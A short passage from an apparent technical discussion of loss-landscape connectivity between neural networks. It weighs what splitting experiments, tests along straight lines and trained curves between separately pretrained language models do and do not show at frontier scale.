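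Comparing models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model is the splitting experiment of Frankle and colleagues with a very late split. The result shows how far fine-tuning moves a model, but leaves open whether two pretraining runs from different random starts would end in the same region. Testing that requires at least two complete pretraining runs of the same architecture, which is expensive for a frontier model.

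The largest models in these experiments have about 7 billion weights, but they were tested only along straight lines between transformed copies. Trained curves between separately pretrained language models were tested only on models of up to about 50 million weights. None of the experiments covers independent runs at the size of current frontier models, or models after the reinforcement learning that now follows pretraining. They also don't measure whether abilities such as reasoning or programming survive along a path between two large language models. This is worth checking separately because, in the diffusion experiments, output quality fell while the training loss stayed low.
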